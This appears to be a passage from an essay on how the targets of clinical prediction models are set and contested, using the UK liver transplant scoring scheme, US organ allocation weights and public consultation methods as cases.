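The scheme favours older patients over younger ones, even though it is meant to give livers to the people who would gain the most life. In 2024 Antony Attia and colleagues published a study of this effect in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. They took the ages and blood test results of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between December 2002 and November 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for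 the waiting list. The researchers used representative synthetic data for the score's other inputs and calculated its prediction for each patient.

The older and younger patients were equally ill by the usual measures. For example, both groups had a median score of 56 on UKELD, the British counterpart of the American MELD score. But their median predicted benefits were very different, as the table shows.

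| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the prediction without a transplant, where the groups are 598 days apart. They are only 26 days apart on the prediction with a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough that they would probably get an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, to reach that score.

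A young patient clearly has to be much sicker than an older one to get the same score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, went further, telling the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. That seems too strong, since Attia's results suggest that some very ill young patients could.

The scheme counts survival only up to five years, so it ignores any years that young people would gain after that. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for three years without a transplant and 30 with one, and a 65-year-old would live for one year without and 12 with. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 27 years and the older one 11. But over five years, the younger patient gains only two years and the older one four, so the older patient gets the liver.

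The limit also makes survival after a transplant look much the same for everyone. Doctors generally list only patients they expect to live at least five years after the operation, so most patients come close to the maximum. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need. American predictions for people awaiting livers had a similar weakness, since they ranked patients much better by survival without a transplant than by survival with one.

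The developers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods. In 2015, three years before the scheme started, a patient group objected that the limit would undercount what younger adults stood to gain. Narayanan and colleagues could not find out why the developers did not act on this. NHS Blood and Transplant's stated aim is to increase the years of life gained from donated livers, so a score limited to five years does not measure what it is meant to.

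A slightly longer limit might not help much. In the example, a ten-year limit gives the younger patient seven years and the older one nine, so the older patient still comes first. The order changes only if the limit is more than 14 years. This threshold would vary in practice because real patients' survival is uncertain. But predictions that far ahead would rely on people who had transplants long ago, when care was different. Counting a whole lifetime could also give poorer people lower priority, as can happen when models predict the years of life gained from lung cancer screening.

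It is also unclear how much of the age difference is an error. Older people on the American waiting list die at a much higher rate than young adults, so a prediction that they will die sooner without a transplant is partly right. But Attia's team warn that short follow-up and biases in waiting list data could make the predictions inaccurate. For instance, if centres used to find livers quickly for young patients who got worse, few of those patients would have died waiting, and a model could overestimate how long young people live without a transplant. The study can't settle this because it compared the score's predictions only with each other, not with what happened to patients.

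### Liver cancer

The same prediction went wrong for people with liver cancer. Given two otherwise identical patients, the original score predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) used the scheme to argue for greater transparency in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. In the scheme's first three years, people with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

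The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using different data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways, and compare the result with the pneumonia model that made asthma look protective. Some patients need a transplant because of a tumour although the rest of their liver still works fairly well. They may well live longer on average than patients whose livers are failing, but developing a tumour would not reduce the risk to a patient with a failing liver.

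A reader commenting below the article by Narayanan and colleagues reports that doctors replied in defence of the score, pointing out that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and that cancer often returns after an early transplant. These points could justify ranking some of these patients lower, but not predicting that a tumour prolongs life.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the revision corrected the bias against people with cancer but not the age problem. In April 2025, patient charities were still asking whether the correction had worked.

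### Deaths and waiting times

The scheme's strongest defence is that fewer people died waiting. Allen and colleagues, several of whom helped design the scheme, found that deaths on the list fell significantly in the first two years. Patients also survived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after a transplant was no worse. Attia and colleagues accept that short-term deaths fell, and report that the death rate on the list became similar across ages. If a fair scheme gives everyone the same chance of surviving the wait, this is a considerable achievement.

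It is less clear that the score caused the improvement, because the UK replaced its regional lists with a national one at the same time. That change alone would have sent more livers to very ill patients in areas that had been short of them. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list and better measurement of need explain the improvement. If so, a national list ranked by need might have done about as well.

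The early improvement has not held in every year. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has varied between 6% and 12%. Within two years, it was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The supply of livers and the pandemic also affected these results, so a bad year does not show that the score failed.

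The change lengthened waits for younger patients. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that people aged 26 to 39 had waited 172 days on average before the scheme, about 40 days longer than people over 60. Under the scheme, the gap grew to 156 days. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with a rare complication of cystic fibrosis, had been on the list for two years and was in pain every day.

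The surgeon Nigel Heaton told the BBC that young patients often get worse while they wait, which makes a transplant less likely to succeed. He also argued that they deserve help because they did not cause their disease through drink or drugs. The second argument is weaker, since many older patients did not cause theirs either. The score uses the type of disease only to predict survival, not to judge who is to blame. But a count of deaths does leave out the harm of a long wait.

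Olive McGowan, the chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, replied that the service must prevent deaths on the list and "transplant those who are most in need". Her reply describes fairly well what the score does in practice, but it justifies patients' places in the queue by need, whereas the official goal is benefit.

### What patients and the public were asked

On 3 March 2025, British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited people who had received a liver or were waiting for one, and their families, to complete a survey for NHS Blood and Transplant's review of the scheme. The review covered the scheme's overall goals and how well it was working, so patients could question the choice of benefit as a goal. NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior managers were responsible for the final decision.

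The charity explained need, utility and benefit in plain language, with a table of arguments for and against each. This was probably a better introduction than most patients had had before. Meredith had learned about the score by accident, and health service staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand it. But the table omitted the fact that the five-year limit lowers younger patients' scores. Someone who relied on it could have supported benefit believing that the scheme counted all the years a young person would gain.

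Seven patient organisations sent a joint response on 14 April, which PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) sets out. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. Another 103 people signed the response within a week. The charities accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, and made three main requests:

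- The score should take account of patients' quality of life while they wait.
- The review should look again at the weight given to age, and consider years of life beyond the five-year limit.
- Independent experts should check the calculation, and NHS Blood and Transplant should explain it publicly.

The charities supported the first request with patients' accounts. One person, who was 39 at the time of the transplant, had waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year. Another had itched so badly that they could hardly sleep. The health service had put this patient on the list because of the itching but ranked them by waiting time, so the itching did not shorten their wait.

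The charities acknowledged that quality of life is hard to measure fairly. Patients compete for livers, so a score based on their own reports would reward anyone who exaggerated. The charities asked only for poor quality of life before a transplant to be counted, which would raise the priority of people who are suffering. Counting expected quality of life after a transplant could lower the priority of disabled people.

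The request for transparency was easier to meet. The official policy lists the facts that go into the score but not their weights. For example, it still lists whether the patient is in hospital, although NHS Blood and Transplant set that weight to zero in May 2023 for patients without cancer. Attia's results show why the weights matter, since a reader who saw "age" on the list could easily have assumed that the score favoured younger patients.

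These requests may not represent everyone on the list. People with long-lasting symptoms and long waits had more reason to respond than people the scheme had served quickly, and those who died waiting could not respond. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, had told the BBC that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another. The joint response does not say which patients should wait longer to shorten the wait for younger ones.

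### The recommendations

According to PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025), NHS Blood and Transplant presented draft recommendations in two webinars on 23 September 2025, one for patient charities and one for patients, carers, donor families and the public. Participants could say how satisfied they were and add final comments, but the committee had already written its proposals.

The review's final report does not appear to be public, nor do the survey results, which the charities had asked to see. The fullest public account of the recommendations is PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft dated 29 September. The table compares the existing scheme with the charities' requests and PSC Support's description of the draft proposals.

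| | Scheme since 2018 | Charities' request | Draft recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Benefit | No alternative proposed | Need, defined more broadly than risk of death |
| Time limit | Five years | Consider later years too | No change reported |
| Age | Part of the score | Review its weight | Not to be used "as an unadjusted variable" |
| Quality of life | Not in the score | Include it | Include it, though validated measures are lacking |
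| Explanation | Weights unclear | Publish and check the calculation | Simpler score, with a calculator for patients and doctors |
| Appeals | None against a score | Not mentioned | Introduce immediately |

The committee also proposed bringing patients with cancer and rarer conditions into a single system, with extra points for some diagnoses.

The most important proposal is to change the goal from benefit to need. This answers the complaint about age differently from the charities, which had wanted the scheme to count more of the years that young people gain from a transplant. A score based on need does not count years gained at all, so the five-year limit on survival after a transplant would no longer matter. Young patients would move up only if the new score gave less weight to age or more to their symptoms.

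If older patients die sooner than younger ones with the same blood test results, a score without age would underestimate their risk, and more of them might die waiting. It is unclear whether the committee wants to remove age completely, because PSC Support does not explain what an "adjusted" use of it would be. PSC Support also does not report how much weight quality of life should have. Someone will have to decide, for example, how many months of severe itching should count for as much as a given increase in the risk of death.

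It is unclear how much the consultation influenced these proposals. They match several of the charities' requests, but doctors had been making similar criticisms since at least 2023. People on both sides of the medical debate have also been involved. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, thanks the committee and Doug Thorburn, a co-author of Allen and colleagues' defence of the scheme, for completing the review. Ian Rowe, who co-leads the next phase with the statistician Lisa Mumford, appears to be the Ian Rowe who co-wrote both of Attia's critical papers. Without the survey results, nobody outside the review can tell whether most patients preferred need to benefit, or whether the committee would have recommended need anyway.

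### What has changed since the review

The review entered its implementation phase around the end of 2025. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reports that statisticians were already studying the likely effects of the recommendations in November 2025. In July 2026 its public web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use. By early December 2026, when NHS Blood and Transplant announced its new rules for children's hearts, there had apparently been no public announcement of a new liver score, an appeals process or a starting date.

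So far, the consultation has improved the public explanation of the scheme's goals and contributed to a review that proposed a different goal and different variables. It does not appear to have changed who is offered a liver. A delay is reasonable if statisticians use it to check whether the new score would cause more deaths among older people, but it could be a long one. PSC Support says that some earlier changes to the scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years after the liver advisers agreed them.

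In the meantime, PSC Support wants local centres to keep control of livers donated after the donor's heart has stopped. Doctors can offer these to younger patients whom the national score ranks low, and the charity calls them a lifeline for some people with the disease. But these livers fail more often, so a young person who accepts one to avoid a long wait takes a risk that a patient with a higher score may not face.

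## How consultation can settle the aims of prediction

The British liver review invited patients to comment on the scheme's goals, but outsiders cannot tell how much their comments influenced it. Tal gives consultation a larger role, writing that when people define the same target in conflicting ways, correcting target specification bias requires "an inclusive consultation regarding the precise aims of prediction". Tal does not say whom to consult, or what to do if the people consulted still disagree.

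### Whether the conclusion follows

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A target variable depends on which conditions the decision maker holds equal, and across which patients.
2. Data cannot settle that choice.
3. Patients, physicians, administrators, insurers and policymakers may define the same target in conflicting ways.
4. When they do, they need an inclusive consultation on the aims of the prediction.

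The claim about data is well supported. Tal points out that neither more records from the same hospital, nor different labels, nor a standard fairness test would have revealed the asthma problem. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) found 62 fairness measures in 41 papers, of which 47 compare predictions with recorded outcomes and 15 ignore the outcomes. Which kind to use depends on whether one accepts the recorded outcomes as a fair picture of the patients, and no measure can show whether they are.

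However, people disagree about targets less often than it seems. The insurer and the policymaker want different predictions about the same patient because they face different decisions, and each can have a separate model. Sometimes the decision also determines the counterfactual condition. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue that Tal chose the wrong target for pneumonia, because a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how the patient would do at home, not under ideal care. If they are right, thinking carefully about the decision is enough to correct the target without consulting the public.

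Even where a real conflict remains, it means only that someone has to choose. Doctors could do so, or the law could settle the matter, as Medicare's rules do for nursing care. Tal's conclusion needs a further premise. It could be that the people affected know things the decision maker does not, such as what a long wait is like. That is a reason to ask them, but an expert could still decide. Or it could be that people who bear the consequences of a value judgement are entitled to a say in it. That is a reason to give them some power, although an elected legislature might already have given them enough.

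Legislatures often leave the aim open. In the United States, Congress delegated the rules for allocating organs to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), an organisation of transplant centres, laboratories and groups that recover organs. Weimer (2025), in *Negotiating Values*, suggests that delegating helps legislators avoid blame from constituents who want more favourable rules. The OPTN's guiding principles call for a balance between equity and utility but don't give their relative weights. Consultation seems most useful in cases like this, where the law names several goals and nobody with authority has ranked them.

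### What a panel of experts can agree on

One option is to ask specialists to negotiate a common position. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024) did this for the question of when a clinical prediction model should include race, in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*. Their 14-person panel covered medicine, statistics, computer science, ethics and law, and met online five times between November 2020 and November 2021. Members rated each proposed statement anonymously, saw one another's ratings and comments, discussed and revised the wording, and voted again. A statement passed if at least 75% of those voting agreed. The panel began with seven statements and finished with 31.

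Some of the statements settle an aim. A model for decisions that patients share with their doctors may include race only if race adds information that other available facts do not, the effect is statistically robust, and including it could change some patients' decisions. When a model allocates scarce resources, the choice should depend mainly on whether including race reduces disparities. Ladin and colleagues illustrate this with a diabetes prevention programme for the quarter of patients at highest risk. Black patients would make up 31% of those selected by a model without race and 51% of those selected by a model with it, because the model without race underestimates their risk.

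The panel reached agreement partly by leaving the hardest choices open. It did not say how large a gain in accuracy would justify using race, and one of its 31 statements is that no single definition of fairness is universally accepted. The high threshold for agreement was meant to protect minority views within the panel, but it also favours statements general enough for almost everyone to accept.

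Ladin and colleagues acknowledge that a different group might weigh the harms differently, and that their discussions reflect American circumstances. They held two focus groups with patients and presented the results to the panel at its final meeting, so the patients could comment on the guidance but could not influence the earlier rounds.

### Interviews about a particular tool

No one can tell from general guidance how a model will go wrong in a particular hospital. Stanford Health Care assesses AI tools before adopting them under a framework called FURM, short for "fair, useful and reliable AI models". The assessment includes interviews with people who would build, use or be affected by the tool. Interviewers ask, for example, whether any group of patients is more likely to be harmed than others.

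*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) describes assessments of three tools, for which researchers interviewed 28 people, including 11 patients. The interviews produced a list of 11 groups that might be at risk.

| Tool | What it predicts | Groups that interviewees raised |
|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Whether the next laboratory result will be stable, so that doctors can skip the test | Patients taking blood thinners, with low platelets, having chemotherapy or on dialysis; patients grouped by length of stay, or by illness, such as cancer or sepsis |
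| HeartRead | Whether an ECG suggests a rare thickening of the heart muscle | Young Black athletes |
| SendOff | Whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days | Patients with limited English, low income or unstable housing; patients from outside Stanford; patients with conditions such as diabetes, frailty or mental illness |

Developers would probably have missed some of these groups. Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 published studies of fairness in medical AI and found that 90% grouped patients by demographic attributes such as sex or race. None of the studies looked at disability or at patients with limited English.

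The interviewers had asked about harm, but some of the answers are also relevant to choosing the target. A clinician explained that a patient who has recently bled and is restarting blood thinners needs several more days of tests, even if the results have been stable. LabAlert predicts whether the next result will be stable, but the clinician wants to know whether it would be safe to skip the test. In the case of SendOff, patients may return to hospital because they could not read their discharge instructions. A hospital could predict their risk as things are, or their risk if everyone had instructions in their own language, and it could use the two predictions to guide different kinds of help.

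The method depends on what the interviewees know. One clinician could not think of any way LabAlert might treat racial groups unequally, which is weak evidence that it doesn't. Patients raised or helped to raise only three of the 11 groups, all for SendOff, perhaps because it is easier to picture going home from hospital than to judge an algorithm that reads ECGs. Acting on the answers can also be hard, since hospitals don't reliably record patients' housing or limited English. Mahamadou and colleagues do not report that any of the three tools changed as a result.

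### Weighing goals in pairs

Interviews reveal concerns but not how much each should count. The OPTN tried to measure this when it began replacing its allocation rules with *continuous distribution*, in which each patient has a single score:

Score = the sum, over all goals, of weight × the patient's rating on that goal

The older organ allocation rules sorted patients into 132 categories for kidneys and 367 for livers, and a patient just inside a boundary could have much better access than one just outside it. *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design* (Weimer, 2025) lists the new system's five goals: saving the sickest patients, long survival after a transplant, fair chances for people who are hard to match, access for groups such as children and past living donors, and efficient placement of organs.

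The OPTN used the *analytic hierarchy process* to find the weights. Participants see two goals at a time, described as types of patient, and rate how much more important one is than the other on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely). Software then calculates the weights that best fit all the answers.

Suppose someone says that urgency matters three times as much as survival after a transplant, and survival twice as much as waiting time. To be consistent, they should also say that urgency matters six times as much as waiting time, which gives weights of 67% for urgency, 22% for survival and 11% for waiting time. If they say instead that urgency and waiting time matter equally, the method still produces weights of 46% for urgency, 28% for survival and 26% for waiting time, so urgency gets almost twice the weight of waiting time.

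A *consistency ratio* can detect such answers. It is about 0.3 in this example, and users of the method generally want it below 0.10. *A peer-review decision support tool for research funding decision-making* describes an exercise in which several expert raters were moderately to highly inconsistent. The researchers kept all the answers to preserve the range of views and relied on averaging to smooth out the inconsistencies, but the average of inconsistent answers may not reflect what anyone wants.

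#### Lungs

The OPTN first estimated the weights implied by its old rules for allocating lungs. According to slides published by OptumHealth Education (2022), the distance between donor and patient accounted for 81% of the implied score. Few people would have said that figure reflected their values. The OPTN (2020) then found that the weights its lung committee chose differed from both the implied weights and those chosen by the wider transplant community, and the committee focused its discussions on these differences.

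Staff also taught the committee to think in *exchange rates*, meaning how much of one attribute has the same effect on the score as a given amount of another. In the medical part of the lung score, urgency then had two-thirds of the weight and survival after a transplant had one-third. The OPTN (2020) reported that participants were interested in changing this balance.

Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, put the proposal to the OPTN's board that December. The score that came into use in 2023 has these weights:

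| Goal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Urgency | 25% |
| Survival after a transplant | 25% |
| Access for patients under 18 | 20% |
| Access for patients who are hard to match | 15% |
| Efficient placement | 10% |
| Access for past living donors | 5% |

Urgency and survival now count equally, and distance matters far less than before. The trade-offs are also visible. Being under 18 adds 20 points, four-fifths of the maximum for urgency. Someone who thinks that is too generous can object to the specific number, which was hardly possible with hundreds of categories.

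#### Kidneys

Such weights depend heavily on who takes part, as the kidney exercise shows. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports 431 participants, of whom 65% worked in transplant hospitals, 10% were patients and 1% were members of the public or others. Most of those counted as patients had already received a transplant or were relatives of someone who had, so people still waiting for a kidney had very little influence.

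Larkin gives the overall results in two ways. Counting everyone equally skews the results towards the views of hospital staff. Weighting the six groups equally corrects this, but gives a handful of people in the "general public/other" group as much weight as about 280 hospital professionals. Neither version shows what patients in general want, and Larkin reminds the committees that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey".

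The wording of the patient descriptions also mattered. Participants ranked urgency highest and closeness to the donor hospital lowest, but the exercise described the urgent patient as someone who could no longer have dialysis and might soon die, and the nearby patient as a short drive away. Urgency might have ranked lower with a less extreme example. Four days after the exercise opened, the OPTN reworded the nearby patient's description to make clear that the alternative was a very long flight.

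Some participants objected to the comparisons themselves. One pointed out that a child would normally be expected to survive longer after a transplant, so it made little sense to choose between a child and a patient with good long-term prospects. Another thought that urgency should hardly count for kidneys because hospitals could exaggerate it. These objections would not have been visible from the weights alone. Weimer found that, for organs other than lungs, the exercises became more useful for gathering comments than for producing numbers.

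### Citizens' juries and patients' questions

In a *citizens' jury*, organisers choose one or two dozen people to reflect the make-up of the population. Over several days, the jurors hear and question expert witnesses, discuss the issue and vote. They don't select themselves and they have time to learn, which addresses two weaknesses of the kidney exercise.

Learning matters in a consultation because people's first reactions can be unstable. In the focus groups described in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, members of the public knew little about the existing rules and gave inconsistent preferences. No group could agree on which criteria to use. Participants wanted organs to go to the most urgent patients who could also expect the best outcomes, which avoids the choice between need and utility.

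Sabine van der Veer and colleagues ran two five-day British juries on medical AI, each with 18 jurors, and published the results in 2021. In the medical scenarios, which included matching kidneys to patients, jurors generally preferred a more accurate system to one that could explain its decisions. This shows that ordinary people can handle a technical trade-off, but the jurors took each system's accuracy as given. A jury on the aims of prediction would first have to ask what the system should be accurate about.

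A representative jury can also overlook small groups. The heart condition that HeartRead is meant to detect affects about one person in 500, so only about one in 25 juries of 20 people would include someone who has it. Organisers can invite such patients as witnesses, but witnesses would have no vote. A majority free to choose any target could favour common diseases over rare ones. Anti-discrimination law and minimum guarantees for every group limit that risk better than a larger jury would.

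Voting can also fail to produce a clear winner, however much the jurors learn. Suppose a third of jurors rank need first, then benefit, then utility; a third rank benefit first, then utility, then need; and a third rank utility first, then need, then benefit. Two-thirds then prefer need to benefit, benefit to utility, and utility to need. Whichever goal wins, most jurors would have preferred one of the others, and the order in which pairs of goals are put to a vote can decide the result.

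Clinical trials offer a more modest way of involving patients, which may suit prediction better. Since 2019, international guidance has recommended that trial planners define an *estimand*, the exact treatment effect they want to estimate, including how to count patients who stop the treatment. Suppose 100 people start a drug and 30 stop because of side effects. Symptoms improve in 42 of the 70 who continue and six of the 30 who stop. The success rate is 48% if researchers count everyone who improved, and 42% if they count stopping as failure. Someone confident of tolerating the drug would want a third figure, the success rate if everyone continued, which researchers would have to estimate.

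Patients do not need statistical training to say which of these questions they want answered. In 2023 Suzie Cro and colleagues published a tool, developed with members of the public, to help researchers start discussing such questions with patients. Developers of prediction models could do the same. A patient starting dialysis could say whether they want to know their risk of death allowing for a possible transplant or their risk without one, and the answer would directly determine the counterfactual condition. But developers have to explain anything that would change patients' minds, such as how the British liver score's five-year limit affects younger people.

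### Four ways to handle a remaining conflict

If people still disagree after a consultation, the simplest solution is for an accountable body to set one target. Everyone then knows the rule, and patients can challenge mistakes in applying it. The drawback is that some people's aims are left out entirely, and the body may favour its own members. Weimer observed more than 100 OPTN committee meetings and is impressed by its use of expertise and its openness about values. But Weimer also finds that its member organisations have substantial influence and contributed to the large number of organ offers that hospitals reject.

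If the parties face separate decisions, such as an insurer setting a budget and a patient choosing a treatment, developers can build a model for each and avoid an unnecessary compromise. But each model needs its own testing and upkeep, and staff may use one for the wrong purpose. Separate models also don't help when the parties' interests conflict over a single decision, such as which of several patients receives a liver.

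A weighted combination gives every goal some influence, but the weights can be harder to interpret than they look. In the British example, two of the invented liver patients, A and C, would live for 200 and 500 days without a transplant. A transplant would give A another 1,000 days and C another 1,100. If the score counts both need and benefit in days, A comes first whenever need has more than 25% of the weight.

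Now suppose the scheme scores patients on each goal from 0 to 100, with 100 for the highest-ranked patient on the list and 0 for the lowest. The third patient, B, would live for 900 days without a transplant and gain 800 days from one, so B scores 0 on both goals. With 45% of the weight on need, A scores 81.7 and C scores 80.7, so A gets the liver. If B, who had no chance of getting the liver, leaves the list, A scores 45 and C scores 55, so C gets it instead.

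*Use of the Analytic Hierarchy Process for Medication Decision-Making* describes a version of the pairwise method that avoids such reversals. Rating each patient on fixed scales, regardless of who else is waiting, also avoids them. But the scales then affect the outcome as much as the weights do, so consulting people only about the weights leaves out half of the decision.

The last option is to show how each target changes the ranking before anyone chooses one. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes software that cut the time to simulate a year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. Its developers simulated 50,000 policies, gave committee members a website to compare the results, and highlighted four policies that balanced the goals differently. Weimer reports that the weights then served less to express values and more as settings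 to adjust until the predicted results looked best.

This seems a better way to ask people what they value, because most people can judge an outcome more easily than a percentage. But participants have to trust the simulation, and whoever picks the four policies out of 50,000 has already made much of the decision. The method works for designing rules in advance but not when a liver has just become available, so someone still has to choose a rule.

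### Counterfactual predictions as public reasons

Comparing targets in this way requires predictions that people with different aims can all use. Zezulka and Genin argue that counterfactual predictions meet this need. Political philosophers call a consideration a *public reason* if everyone in a debate can accept it as a plausible basis for a decision, even if they disagree about what to decide.

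Ordinary predictions fail this test because they reflect past policy, as the pneumonia model's did. Predictions designed to carry out one side's policy fail because they leave out information the other side needs. In Zezulka and Genin's main example, officials have 100 places on a job-training course. Some want to help the workers with the worst prospects, and others want to help those who would gain most. A list of the 100 neediest workers does not show how much training would help them, and a list of the 100 who would gain most does not show how badly off they are, so neither side can tell whether it could accept the other's proposal.

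If officials instead have two predictions for each worker, one with training and one without, both sides can estimate the effects of either policy. Zezulka and Genin call predictions *discourse supportive* if they let each person in a debate evaluate the options by their own goals and by everyone else's. Using Swiss data, they found that giving training places to the workers at highest risk would narrow the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men without raising the overall rate, because training helped those workers more. The two sides could therefore agree on a policy for different reasons. Zezulka and Genin caution that in other cases one policy may not serve both goals.

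The argument applies well to liver transplants. The British score gives only the days that A, B and C would each gain, so it does not show that A would die within seven months without a transplant. Publishing predicted survival both with and without a transplant would let supporters of need, utility or benefit work out the ranking they prefer and see what the others would lose under it.

But such predictions are neutral only between policies that people judge by the predicted outcome. Someone who cares about severe itching, or about what happens after five years, cannot use two five-year survival figures to evaluate the policies. By Zezulka and Genin's definition, the predictions are then not discourse supportive for that person. People therefore need to discuss which outcomes to predict, and over what period, before the predictions can inform the rest of the debate.

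The two predictions may also differ in quality. With the American liver models, for example, supporters of need would have better evidence than supporters of utility. Zezulka and Genin accept that such estimates rest on assumptions that need justifying case by case. They also concede that statistical methods struggle with untried options, so past policy limits which alternatives a debate can consider. Even so, two uncertain predictions are a better basis for discussion than a single risk score or a finished ranking, provided people can see the uncertainty.

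### What makes a decision legitimate

Good evidence does not guarantee agreement, and patients who lose may reasonably ask why they should accept the result. In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin addressed this question for health insurers that refuse to pay for some treatments. They argued that people who disagree about fairness in health care can still accept a decision if the process meets four conditions, which they called *accountability for reasonableness*:

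1. Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone.
2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
3. Revision and appeals: people can challenge decisions, and the body can change them in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: someone makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

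The British liver scheme fell short of at least two of these conditions, because it did not publish the score's weights or let patients appeal against their scores. A hospital could apply them to a prediction model by publishing the target, the conditions it holds equal and its reasons for both, and by letting patients dispute all three. Ladin and colleagues' panel drew on Daniels to recommend a fair procedure, with public involvement, for cases where principles of fair allocation conflict.

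The four conditions don't determine which target to choose, because fair-minded people could accept the reasons for either need or benefit. They also don't make consultation a separate requirement. An expert committee could meet all four by publishing good reasons and hearing appeals, which counts against reading Tal's conclusion as a strict rule. But a committee that never asks patients may misjudge which reasons they would accept, and it is more likely to overlook a symptom such as itching. Consultation can therefore help to meet the relevance condition even if the committee keeps the final decision.

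### Whether consultation has changed anything

The lung score is the clearest case in which a structured consultation altered a model used to decide who receives treatment. Weimer, who watched the process, concludes that the results of the pairwise exercise influenced the lung rules. In the other cases, the evidence does not show that a model changed. The Stanford interviews identified new groups to check, the GUIDE panel produced guidance that developers may or may not follow, and the British liver review has produced proposals.

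Evidence that consultation improved patients' outcomes is weaker still. Alcorn told a conference that early modelling predicted the OPTN's new policies would reduce deaths on the waiting list by more than a third. Even if deaths fell by that much, it would be hard to separate the effect of consulting people from the effect of abolishing the old geographic boundaries, which experts might have done on their own.

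The lung score has also had problems. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) reports that federal officials found a rise in lungs going to patients out of the official order, and that the rise coincided with the new score. If hospitals pass over the patients whom the score ranks highest, the negotiated weights no longer fully determine who gets a lung. By November 2025 the lung committee was considering changes. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, has published a letter asking decision makers to pause, communicate clearly and include patients' voices, so patients' role in designing the score evidently did not assure them of a say in revising it.

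Organisers could make the effect of a consultation easier to judge by writing down the target, the conditions held equal and any weights beforehand, then publishing what they changed and why. The OPTN came close to this for lung allocation, because it estimated the weights in its old rules before asking anyone what the new weights should be.
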